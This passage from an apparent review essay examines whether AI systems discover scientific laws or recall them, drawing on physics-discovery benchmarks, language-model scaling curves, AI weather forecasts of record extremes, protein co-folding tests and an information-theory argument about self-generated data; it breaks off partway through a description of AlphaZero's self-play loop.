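But the network's design included Newton's second and third laws, and the assumption that physics is the same everywhere and in every direction. These help a lot. The second law turns accelerations into forces. By the third law, Jupiter pulls the Sun as hard as the Sun pulls Jupiter, so the ratio of their accelerations gives the ratio of their masses, which can't be calculated from the orbit of a single light planet. The symmetries mean that the force between two bodies can depend only on their positions relative to each other. The network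 still had to learn from real observations how the force depends on mass and distance. That is an impressive result, but the network found only one law, within a theory already built into it.

The system in *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) started with less physics and had no concept of mass, force or energy. It received 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes, each described by its objects, geometry, settings, positions and times.

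AI-Newton formed such concepts as it went along. It defined velocity as the rate at which position changes. It defined mass by how far a ball stretches the spring it hangs from, so a ball that stretches the same spring twice as far has twice the mass. It could also define mass by how fast a ball bobs on a spring. Physicists call these two quantities gravitational and inertial mass. AI-Newton detected that they were numerically equal and kept only one.

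AI-Newton found general laws partly by modifying ones that had failed. For example, kinetic energy stays the same when balls bounce off each other elastically, but not when a ball is attached to a spring. The program searched for a simple term to add and found the energy stored in the spring. Adding further terms for gravity led to the full law of energy conservation. On average, it formed about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law.

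Fang and colleagues still built a good deal into AI-Newton. They gave it a category for properties that belong to a single object, and a rule that any conserved quantity should become a concept. The experiments were already sorted into balls, springs and slopes, and ranged from very simple to complicated. AI-Newton is good evidence that a machine can form physical concepts, but weak evidence that deep learning does so, because most of the system manipulates symbols and a neural network only helps choose what to study next.

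### Telling discovery from recall

A language model has built-in assumptions because its training data includes textbooks. If it outputs Newton's law when given planetary data, it may have recognised the problem and reproduced a memorised answer. Researchers have tried several ways to rule this out.

*LLM-SRBench*, a set of 239 problems that Shojaee and colleagues published in 2025, includes known laws disguised as unfamiliar equations. For instance, a problem might ask for the distance between two bodies given the force. However, a model can still solve such a problem by recalling the original law and rearranging it.

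Another way is to change the law. In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) altered 12 laws of physics to make 108 new ones, for example by changing an exponent. They put each new law in three settings, making 324 tasks. In the simplest, the model chooses the inputs and sees the law's output directly. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system, so a model investigating gravity may see only how bodies move and must infer the force from that motion.

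GPT-5 found the right form of the law, not counting the values of constants, in 75.9% of tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 65.4%. With the most heavily altered laws in the most complex systems, their scores fell to 40.3% and 16.7%, and none of the other nine models reached 6%. These are 2025 models, and OpenAI and Google have since released several newer generations.

Measurement noise at a level of just 0.0001 reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12–16%. As the noise increased to 0.1, the formulas' predictions stayed about as good, but fewer of the formulas had the right form.

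Recall can still help a model find a law that has been altered. Suppose gravity in the altered world falls off as 1/r^1.5. A model that has memorized the usual formula can measure the force at distances 1 and 2, find that it shrinks by a factor of about 2.83, and calculate that the new exponent is 1.5, since 2^1.5 ≈ 2.83. This takes a sensible experiment and some reasoning, but the model already had the rest of the formula.

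Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, make a similar criticism of NewtonBench and use stranger simulated worlds. Some of the 22 worlds have invisible particles, extra dimensions or forces that change over time. The model places test particles, receives noisy data on their paths, and submits a written explanation and a program that predicts motion. To pass, it needs a prediction error below 10% of the variation in the paths and a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 for the explanation.

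Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds with one attempt at each and 50.0% with five. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% and 36.4%, although its predictions were the most accurate among the 11 models. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, passed only 4.5% with five attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, so these scores are probably out of date. The best models failed mostly when the world had a hidden part. In a typical failure, a model didn't measure at enough different times to notice that the force was changing.

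A test can also forbid the usual physics terms. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a world in which force equals mass times velocity, so a steady push produces a steady speed. The model has to infer the rule from 12 plain observations without using words such as "velocity", "mass" or "friction", which prevents it from simply naming a textbook concept. But a similar rule was part of Aristotle's physics, which many books cover, so the world isn't completely unfamiliar.

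The last approach is to invent formulas. LSR-Synth, part of LLM-SRBench, adds new terms to established equations so that no model can have seen the complete formula before. In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked whether solving these problems takes any scientific knowledge. They wrote a simple program that gets no information about what the variables mean. It has a fixed library of powers, sines, exponentials, logarithms and some products, with 60 terms for a problem with three variables. In each of up to five rounds, it adds the term that reduces the error most and refits the whole formula.

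| Source of the terms | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed library | 77.7% |
| Language model | 49.8% |
| Language model, with variables renamed and the subject hidden | 41.1% |
| Fixed library plus language model | 77.3% |
| Powers and simple products only | 27.5% |
| Powers and simple products plus language model | 58.1% |

A problem counts as solved if the formula is within 1% of the truth at more than 95% of in-distribution test points. The language model did better when it knew the subject, but it mostly suggested terms that the standard library already had, so it helped only when Yao's group removed those terms from the library. In one population problem, for example, it supplied the fractional power needed to recover a growth rate containing P^(1/3). The group got similar results in single runs with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and two other older models. Newer models might propose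 better terms.

A new formula doesn't by itself show that a model used scientific insight, because a blind search may find it too. But the blind search didn't find many laws. Only 39.5% of its formulas stayed almost exact on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, and only 19.8% had the right form.

### Real data and hidden laws

The most informative test so far, SciLaws-Bench, combines real measurements with altered laws. Huang, Liu and colleagues introduced it in September 2026 in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* Its 118 problems come from 381 papers in six disciplines, and mostly concern formulas that scientists are still trying to improve. They tested 14 models, each of which could run code and had up to 30 turns per problem.

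In the first setting, a model receives real data and has to propose a formula. Its fit score on data it hasn't seen is, for most measures of error,

fit = 1 − ½ × (error of the new formula / error of the best published formula)

with a minimum of 0. Matching the best published formula gives 0.5, halving its error gives 0.75, and a perfect prediction gives 1. A separate validity score is the share of scientific requirements that the formula meets. For example, a quantity that can't be negative should never come out negative.

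In the second setting, the model investigates a simulator that follows a hidden law, which AI agents created by changing a published one. For example, a formula for how the ground shakes in an earthquake might gain a term for energy lost as the waves travel. The model starts with no data and can take a limited number of measurements, which include realistic noise. It scores 0.5 for recovering the published formula, 0.75 for also finding most of the added terms, and 1 for the complete law.

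| Model | Fit | Validity | Hidden-law recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 | 51.3% | 82.9% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1% | 81.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9% | 80.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46.1% | 74.6% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 44.0% | 81.3% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6% | 56.0% | 33.5% |

On average, then, GPT-6's formulas fitted about as well as the best formulas scientists had published. Its 72.5% score on hidden laws includes partial credit, and it fully recovered 42% of them. It ran at a medium reasoning setting, and stronger models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were available by December 2026.

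GPT-6's lead over GPT-5.5 is clear only for hidden laws. The differences in fit and validity are small enough to be chance. This suggests that the newer model is better at working out an unfamiliar rule through experiments. That skill is more relevant to finding laws than the ability to fit a fixed dataset. However, AI agents wrote the hidden laws, so the laws may be changes that a language model would readily guess.

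Huang's group measured recall directly by giving each model only the names of a problem's inputs and output and asking five times for the best published formula. A formula counted as recalled if at least three of the five answers had the right structure. Of the 118 formulas, 11 were recalled by all 14 models, 61 by only some of them, and 46 by none.

Recall helped models find the published part of a hidden law. On average, they recovered this part in 92% of the problems whose formula every model recalled and 61% of those whose formula no model recalled. But they found the complete law in only 12–13% of the problems in both groups. On a problem about how liquids absorb light, all 14 models recovered the well-known Beer–Lambert law, but none found everything that had been added to it. GPT-6 found the complete law in 39% of the 46 problems whose formula no model recalled, which is good evidence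 that it does more than recall formulas.

With real data, models beat the published formula more often when they couldn't recall it. They did so in 36% of the problems that no model recalled, compared with 12% of those that every model recalled. For GPT-6, the figures were 59% and 36%. This may be because obscure formulas leave more room for improvement, or because a model that recalls a good formula stops looking for a better one.

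Even when a model can't recall a formula from the names of its variables, its eventual answer may not be new. One of the 46 problems concerns how much carbon dioxide a material absorbs at a given pressure. GPT-5.5 tried four formulas that chemists already have names for and submitted the Tóth formula, which slightly beat the best published formula in the benchmark. The model recalled the candidates and used the data to choose among them. Human scientists often work this way too, so a sharp division between recall and discovery can be misleading.

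### Good fits and bad laws

SciLaws-Bench also directly tests whether a better fit means a better law. Huang's group compared pairs of models that had worked on the same problem and achieved different fits. The model with the better fit also had the higher validity score in only 53.6% of 9,279 comparisons, with ties in validity counting as half; chance would give 50%. Even when the fits differed by at least 0.4, the figure was only 66.4%.

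Qwen3.7-Max, for example, had the best fit of any model on a problem about how gold nuclei capture neutrons. But its formula had a second peak that isn't in the data, and it failed a check for fitted numbers hidden outside the declared formula, so its validity score was zero.

Another problem is to find a formula for a ratio that describes how electric charge is spread inside a proton. This ratio depends on a quantity called Q², which is larger when an electron hits the proton harder. The model gets 37 measurements with Q² up to 1.83 and is tested on values from 2.07 to 5.85. GPT-5.4-mini tried six kinds of formula that fitted the measurements almost equally well, but their predictions at Q² = 5.85 ranged from 0.088 to 1.02. It submitted one of the formulas in between and came third of the 14 models, with a fit score of 0.44. Eight models scored zero for fit, although seven of them had perfect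 validity scores, meaning that their formulas behaved as physics requires.

This is the no-free-lunch problem with real data. The measurements weren't enough to distinguish between the six formulas, so the choice depended on GPT-5.4-mini's plausibility assessment. Vafa and colleagues faced a related difficulty when they used symbolic regression on the orbit network, because a search always returns some formula.

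### Choosing the best candidate

Models often try a better formula than the one they submit. Huang's group later scored the formulas that the models had tried on the real data. For GPT-5.4-mini, the best of these beat the submitted one by an average of 0.14 in fit. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was only 0.03 to 0.04. Some gap is unavoidable because the models couldn't see the test data.

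Extra attempts didn't help much without a good way to choose among them. Huang's group had GPT-5.4-mini solve each problem 20 times and then pick its best answer. With ideal choices, going from 5 attempts to 20 would have raised the fit score by 4.5 points and the validity score by 5.3, but the model's own choices raised each by less than 2. When it picked from groups of five, 60% of the time another answer in the group was at least as good on both scores and better on one, so the model wasn't just trading fit against validity. Language models have similar trouble judging research proposals.

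Models can also settle on an answer too soon. In DiscoverPhysics, GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after about four rounds of experiments, while its prediction error kept falling. Wiemann's group interpret this as the model choosing a law early and then adjusting the numbers in it. Claude Opus 4.7 started out worse but kept improving up to 16 rounds, and it benefited more than GPT-5.5 from choosing its own experiments instead of getting random ones.

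Zheng's group found something similar when they let models run code. GPT-4.1's score rose from 5.8% to 18.9%, because the model could leave the arithmetic to the computer, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 50.6% to 40.9%. The stronger models tended to use code to fit the formula they already had. The group suspect that this made them less likely to look for a different one, though the evidence is only correlational.

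Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, classified the failures of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On NewtonBench, the most common failure was making a claim that the model's own data didn't support. On a set of chemistry problems, it was considering too narrow a range of hypotheses. In about a quarter of the failures on both, the model recognised that the evidence contradicted its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis.

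Yu's group then built a tool that records each hypothesis, the evidence for and against it, and open questions. At each proposal step, the model has to generate four hypotheses and choose one based on how well the evidence supports it and whether it opens a new direction. The model also has to review the whole record before submitting an answer. With the same models and number of experiments, the tool improved accuracy over the best alternative by up to 19.9% on NewtonBench and 21.0% on the chemistry problems. The networks' weights hadn't changed, so the gains came from a better procedure for choosing, checking and revising hypotheses, which is encouraging because a procedure is easier to fix than a lack of knowledge.

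### Formulas that nobody had published

Somebody already knew every law in the simulated tests. Finding a law new to science would be a stronger result, and there are a few candidates. In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues trained a network on detailed simulations of dark matter, the unseen material that makes up most of the matter in the universe. They then used symbolic regression to extract a formula from the network. The formula predicts how concentrated a clump of dark matter is from the masses of nearby structures, and no formula for this was known before. On data unlike the training data, the formula was more accurate than the network. This is consistent with the network having learned a compact rule along with a lot of irrelevant detail.

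In a more recent case, from SciLaws-Bench, 14 models had to find a formula for the efficiency of chillers, the machines that cool water for air conditioning in large buildings. None of them could recall the best published formula. GPT-5.5 proposed a formula with a new form that scored 0.81 for fit, which corresponds to an error about 60% smaller than the published formula's. The score comes from groups of data that the model hadn't seen, after a few constants were refitted for each group, so the formula does carry over to some new cases.

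I would call this a useful new formula but not yet a new law. Huang and colleagues caution that beating a published formula doesn't show that a model has found the underlying mechanism, and the published formulas for machines like chillers are often rough approximations. To count as a law, GPT-5.5's formula would also have to work in conditions the data didn't cover, such as a new chiller design or an unusually hot climate.

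## What large real datasets have taught models about language, weather and proteins

The best-known deep learning systems learned from real text, weather records and molecules. Researchers have no known rule to check these systems against, but they can measure how performance changes as the dataset grows and test the models on cases left out of the training data.

### Scaling curves for language models

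As language models and their datasets grow, their loss on unseen text falls along a smooth curve. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite data, and it is above zero because text can't be predicted perfectly. After "the coin came up", for example, even a reader who knows every law of physics can only give "heads" and "tails" half the probability each, for a loss of 0.69.

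Hoffmann's group estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. For their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936, where the last term is the data term. Halving that term takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 12, times as much data. That would be 17 trillion tokens, and the loss would fall by only about 4%. Halving it again would take about 200 trillion tokens. But b is uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments in 2024 and estimated it at about 0.37, in which case each halving takes about 7 times as much data.

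A falling loss on unseen text shows that a model has learned regularities that carry over to more text of the same kind. It is weak evidence that the model has learned a particular law, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens don't depend on that law. Suppose a law of physics matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it raises the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls by ln 9, or about 2.2, so the average falls by 0.00022, which is too little to see on a scaling curve. Learning a punctuation habit that helps slightly with every tenth token would lower the average much more.

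OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes the best case for still taking the loss seriously. On the company's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could reason usefully in steps. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47% across the three models. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He adds that E, the floor of the loss, is unknown, and that near it a small drop in loss may bring a large gain in ability.

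The mathematics is real evidence of something beyond recall, since the solution to an open problem can't be in the training text. But it is hard to attribute it to the text alone, because the models also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for things like solving science problems and writing working code. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that the loss covers only pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. The article, by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the company's own losses for the first time. The figures below come from a Chinese news report on it, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability index combines many benchmarks. The two companies measure loss on different data, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

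| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is less capable. From GPT-4o to o3, the capability index rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. According to 机器之心, the evaluation group METR found that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, but that the index had not sped up to match.

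### Running short of text

The gains this formula predicts depend on having more data. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They expected models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. With Hoffmann's constants, training on 300 trillion tokens would cut the data term from Chinchilla's 0.163 to 0.036. That would achieve most of the possible gain from human text, if the formula, which was fitted to much smaller datasets, still holds at that size. Companies also train on private text and model-written text, though whether the latter can replace human text is disputed.

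Better methods have made the shortage less pressing. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure this from outside. They started with 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models had taken the same tests, so the group fitted a single scale on which each model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. They then related capability to F, the number of operations used in training:

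C = k × ln F + b

Here, k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the training method. To estimate k, Ho's group compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models of the same generation share a training recipe. The estimates of k averaged 0.168, so doubling the computation adds about 0.12 to capability. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Getting the same gain from computation alone would take about 6 times as much computation each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

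Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 a year, so better methods would account for slightly more than half of the total. But the uncertainty is large. Depending on the Llama generation and the statistical error, the yearly saving in computation could be from nothing to 50-fold, and the share due to methods from about a fifth to nine tenths. Kaplan's statement is therefore important support, because Anthropic knows how much computation it used. The company says that outsiders have usually overestimated this amount. If Ho's data also overestimate the computation used for recent models, the calculation underestimates the share due to methods.

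Ho's "algorithmic" progress includes better data as well as better code, because the recipe that the Llama models share covers both. Methods are also hard to separate from size. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a network design that saves 1.1-fold on a training run of 10^20 operations and fourfold on one of 10^25. Part of that benefit appears only with a bigger model, but a formula with one fixed k can credit that part to the method.

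More data alone can't explain the recent gains in language models, because changes in the kind of data they train on, how they train and what the training rewards also affect their inductive bias.

### Forecasting weather from past weather

Physicists know most of the laws that matter for the weather. A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid, estimates its present state from observations, and calculates step by step how air, heat and moisture will move. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading systems. One, called HRES, produces a single detailed forecast, and another produces an ensemble of 50 forecasts whose spread shows how uncertain the outlook is.

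An AI weather model learns how the atmosphere changes by training on decades of past states, usually from a dataset called ERA5. To forecast several days ahead, it predicts the next few hours, takes its own prediction as input, and repeats. ERA5 reconstructs the atmosphere by combining observations with a physics-based model, so a network trained on it learns partly from the output of known equations.

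Learned models now outperform conventional ones on ordinary weather. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, which predicts 84 quantities at every point of a grid with a spacing of about 28 km. The model beat ECMWF's ensemble on 99.2% of the combinations of quantity, height and lead time tested. On average, its five-day forecasts were as accurate as ECMWF's forecasts with a lead time about 27 hours shorter. Its five-day forecasts of a tropical cyclone's position were off by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble.

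WeatherNext Cyclones receives only the two most recent states of the atmosphere, like the orbit network that came closest to Newton's method. It can't continue a long curve, so it has to learn something about how one state leads to the next. What it learns could still be a large collection of local regularities.

Earlier AI models predicted the paths of cyclones well but underestimated their winds. Alet's group attribute this to the training data, in which cyclones are too weak because a grid with 28 km spacing can't resolve their peak winds. To the 20 terabytes of atmospheric data, they added a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, which is only about 10 megabytes. The resulting model, WeatherNext Cyclones, predicted wind speeds better than HAFS, a physics-based model that specialises in hurricanes and uses a much finer grid.

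*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) supports this explanation with a study of 178 cyclones. Two of the operational models had been trained on ERA5 and then on a newer ECMWF dataset. Their cyclones stayed about as strong as those in ERA5, but the models had learned the newer dataset's relation between wind and pressure. Their apparent failure to learn physics was therefore partly accurate learning from blurred data.

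### Weather beyond the record

These cyclone tests mostly resembled the training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for cases that didn't. For each grid point and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. By that standard, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each place and time separately.

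Zhang's group tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, which each give a single forecast. Most of them beat HRES across all weather, but HRES beat them on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated the extremes. Their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if forecasts for each place had a soft cap near the highest value in the training data. A model that only interpolated between past examples would behave this way.

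Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reply that a perfect forecaster could show the same pattern. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If the record is 39 degrees and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42, the best forecast by that measure is the average, 39. On days that break the record, the temperature is 40 or 42, so the forecast is 2 degrees too low on average. On days above 41, it is 3 degrees too low. The forecast appears to have a cap even though it is based on the exact odds. HRES calculates one possible future instead of an average, so it produces extremes more often.

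Zhang's group had anticipated part of this objection. They also selected cases in which the forecast, not the observed weather, broke the record, and HRES still did better. They only suspected that ensembles would have the same weakness. Van Velthoven's group tested this by comparing four AI ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble over land in 2022, using records from 1979 to 2021. Their score covers every place and time, and penalises a forecast for giving too little probability to a record that happened or too much to one that didn't. The table shows how much lower the AI ensembles' penalties were, checked against ERA5.

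| Threshold and lead time | Heat | Cold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the old record, 2 days ahead | 18.0–34.4% | 33.7–40.6% |
| At the old record, 10 days ahead | 1.9–10.1% | 8.9–16.8% |
| Far beyond the old record, 2 days ahead | 55.1–61.7% | 20.0–41.5% |

"Far beyond" means past the record by two standard deviations of the yearly extremes. Heat that extreme occurred in only 28 cases, and ECMWF's ensemble had predicted it about eight times too often, so most of the large advantage for such heat came from fewer false alarms. In those 28 cases, the full forecasts of one AI system, WeatherNext 2, were 17.9% worse than ECMWF's.

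The results for cold are better evidence of extrapolation. All four AI systems had lower penalties than ECMWF on the 203 cases far beyond the old record. WeatherNext 2's average penalty was 0.38 degrees, about half of ECMWF's 0.74. The results for wind were mixed. Three of the AI systems beat ECMWF at the old record, but the fourth, the small GenCast-mini, was 29.1% worse two days ahead. WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were also slightly worse than ECMWF ten days ahead on cases far beyond the record.

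The choice of reference data complicates all these comparisons. When Van Velthoven's group checked ordinary temperature forecasts against ECMWF's own analysis instead of ERA5, three of the four AI systems went from better than ECMWF's ensemble to 43–61% worse. Those three had trained on ERA5 and may have learned its errors along with the weather. Measurements from weather stations avoid much of this problem. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) checked their results against such measurements in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, and AI ensembles still beat ECMWF's on record heat in every region and at every lead time they considered.

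Even the single-forecast models seem to contain more information about extremes than their raw output suggested. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction to every model's forecasts before scoring them. GraphCast and FuXi were then the most informative in most settings, including at record levels. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that AI models and HRES contain similar amounts of information, and that they rank differently mainly because each score penalizes different errors in how often a model predicts extremes. Together, these results make Zhang's soft cap poor evidence that AI models can't extrapolate.

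They don't show that the models can extrapolate very far, either. A temperature that breaks a record in Siberia may be ordinary in Spain, and a model trained on global data has examples from both places. The same may be true of the extreme rain that flooded Dubai in 2024. GraphCast predicted it well, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it resembled past extremes in other regions. An event unlike any in the data would be a harder test. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, a study of the Dubai rain, discusses "gray swans", rare weather events that are physically possible but missing from the historical record.

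In 2025, Sun and colleagues created artificial gray swans by removing storms from the data used to train a model called FourCastNet. They trained one copy on all of the ERA5 dataset, another without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, and others without only those from one ocean basin. They then tested every copy on category 5 cyclones, the strongest class.

The copy trained without strong cyclones made category 5 storms too weak. The copies that lacked them in only one basin still had some skill at predicting them there, so they had carried over what they learned from storms elsewhere. All the copies were about equally accurate on global weather, so the usual scores didn't reveal the failure. The averaging problem can't explain the difference, because the copies had the same design and the same loss. The same physical equations apply to weak and strong storms, but this is the best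 evidence that at least one weather model learned how strong storms behave from examples of strong storms rather than from a law that covers both. FourCastNet is an old model by now, and a newer one might do better on the same test.

Deep learning models can predict rare weather behaviour poorly even when the weather isn't unusually strong. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined cyclones from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the few cyclones that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

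### Proteins and the physics of binding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In the CASP contest, teams predict shapes that experimenters have measured but not yet published. In the 2020 round, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next-best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold 2's predictions were often about as accurate as experimental measurements.

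Forces between atoms make a protein fold, but a program can also use patterns left by evolution as a shortcut to predicting its shape. AlphaFold 2 receives the sequences of related proteins from other species. If a positive amino acid at position 20 usually comes with a negative one at position 75, and both charges are reversed in some species, the two positions probably touch. This regularity helps with natural proteins even if the program has no model of electric charge. It may fail for a sequence altered in a laboratory, because natural selection never acted on the change.

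Some evidence suggests that AlphaFold 2 learned more than this shortcut. In 2022, Roney and Ovchinnikov gave it candidate shapes for proteins but no related sequences, and its confidence scores were very good at ranking accurate shapes above inaccurate ones. They argue that it had learned an approximate version of the energy function that governs folding, and that it needs related sequences mainly to find which region of possible shapes to search.

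Newer systems called co-folding models predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together, which is useful for designing drugs. On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position in about 76% of cases. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (Masters et al., 2025) tested whether such results reflect physics by changing proteins so that the usual placement should no longer be correct.

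One of the proteins Masters's group tested was CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. Positively charged side chains in the protein's pocket hold ATP's negatively charged phosphate groups in place. The group replaced the amino acids that touch ATP with glycine, whose side chain is a single hydrogen atom. This removed most of what holds ATP in the pocket. Given the altered sequence, AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 all still put ATP in its usual place. When the group filled the pocket with the bulky amino acid phenylalanine instead, the predictions were still biased towards the original site, and some had overlapping atoms.

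ATP is common in the training data, so the models had many examples of where it normally goes. The related sequences probably add to the problem, since they come from natural proteins with intact pockets. The test is slightly unfair because a co-folding model always returns a protein and a molecule together, so it cannot indicate that ATP would drift off. But it could have placed the molecule elsewhere, and overlapping atoms are wrong however the task is interpreted.

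*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) reports a similar problem with whole proteins. AlphaFold and ESMFold kept predicting the same structures after mutations that made those structures physically implausible, and their confidence scores did not reliably warn of the problem. The guidance for AlphaFold's public database says that AlphaFold has not been validated for predicting the effects of mutations, and that users shouldn't expect it to produce an unfolded protein when a mutation destabilizes the normal shape.

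Altered pockets are unusual, so a drug designer may care more about natural proteins that differ from the training set. In 2025, Škrinjar and colleagues collected 2,600 protein–molecule structures released after the training cutoff of four co-folding models. Accuracy fell as the structures became less similar to those in the training data, and the group concluded that the models had largely memorised how molecules sit in their pockets. The models did somewhat better with molecules that appeared in several different pockets in the training data. That fits the weather results, in which FourCastNet could forecast strong storms in one ocean after training on strong storms only in others.

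A prediction can be useful without being right about the physics of binding. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) recounts how researchers used AlphaFold 2's structures to search for molecules that bind to a protein. In tests on known cases, the predicted structures gave less accurate binding positions than experimental ones. But when researchers used both kinds of structure to find new candidates and tested them in the laboratory, the two yielded similar numbers of binding molecules of similar quality.

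## Whether a model can learn anything new from data it made itself

Human text is limited, but a language model can generate as much text as its owner will pay for. If models could learn as well from their own output as from human writing, a shortage of human data would no longer hold back their improvement. Information theory seems to rule this out, but AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, seems to show that it is possible.

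### The argument from information theory

Suppose someone flips a bent coin 100 times and gets 60 heads. The best estimate of its chance of heads is 60%, give or take about 5 percentage points. A program that has learned this estimate can simulate 10,000 more flips, and about 6,000 will be heads. Anyone who mistook these for real flips would conclude that the chance is 60%, give or take half a point. But the simulated flips add no information about the coin beyond what the first 100 provided, so the uncertainty is still about 5 points.

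The general form of this result is the data processing inequality:

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

W is the source of the data (here, the coin's bias), X is the data, and Y is the output of any process that works on X alone, with or without added randomness. I is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity contains about another. If X is all of a model's training data and Y is everything the model later writes, Y can't contain more information about the world than X.

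Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record the outcome of a random process, and no fixed procedure applied to the outcome can increase it. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and a fixed procedure can increase this by little more than the length of its own program. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed procedure from a short starting number, so a model that uses them to write text is also a fixed procedure. By either measure of information, a trillion tokens of its output contain hardly more than the model and that starting number.

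### A chess program that learned from the rules

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) given only the rules, with no human games or advice on how to play. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. AlphaZero plays at random at first.

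1. AlphaZero plays a game against itself. Before each move it looks ahead through the more promising continuations, and this search usually gives better move probabilities than the network's first guess.
2. When the game ends, the rules determine the result: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.
3. Training moves the network's estimates towards the actual result, and its move probabilities towards those from the search.
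4. The improved network plays the next game, so its next search starts from better guesses.

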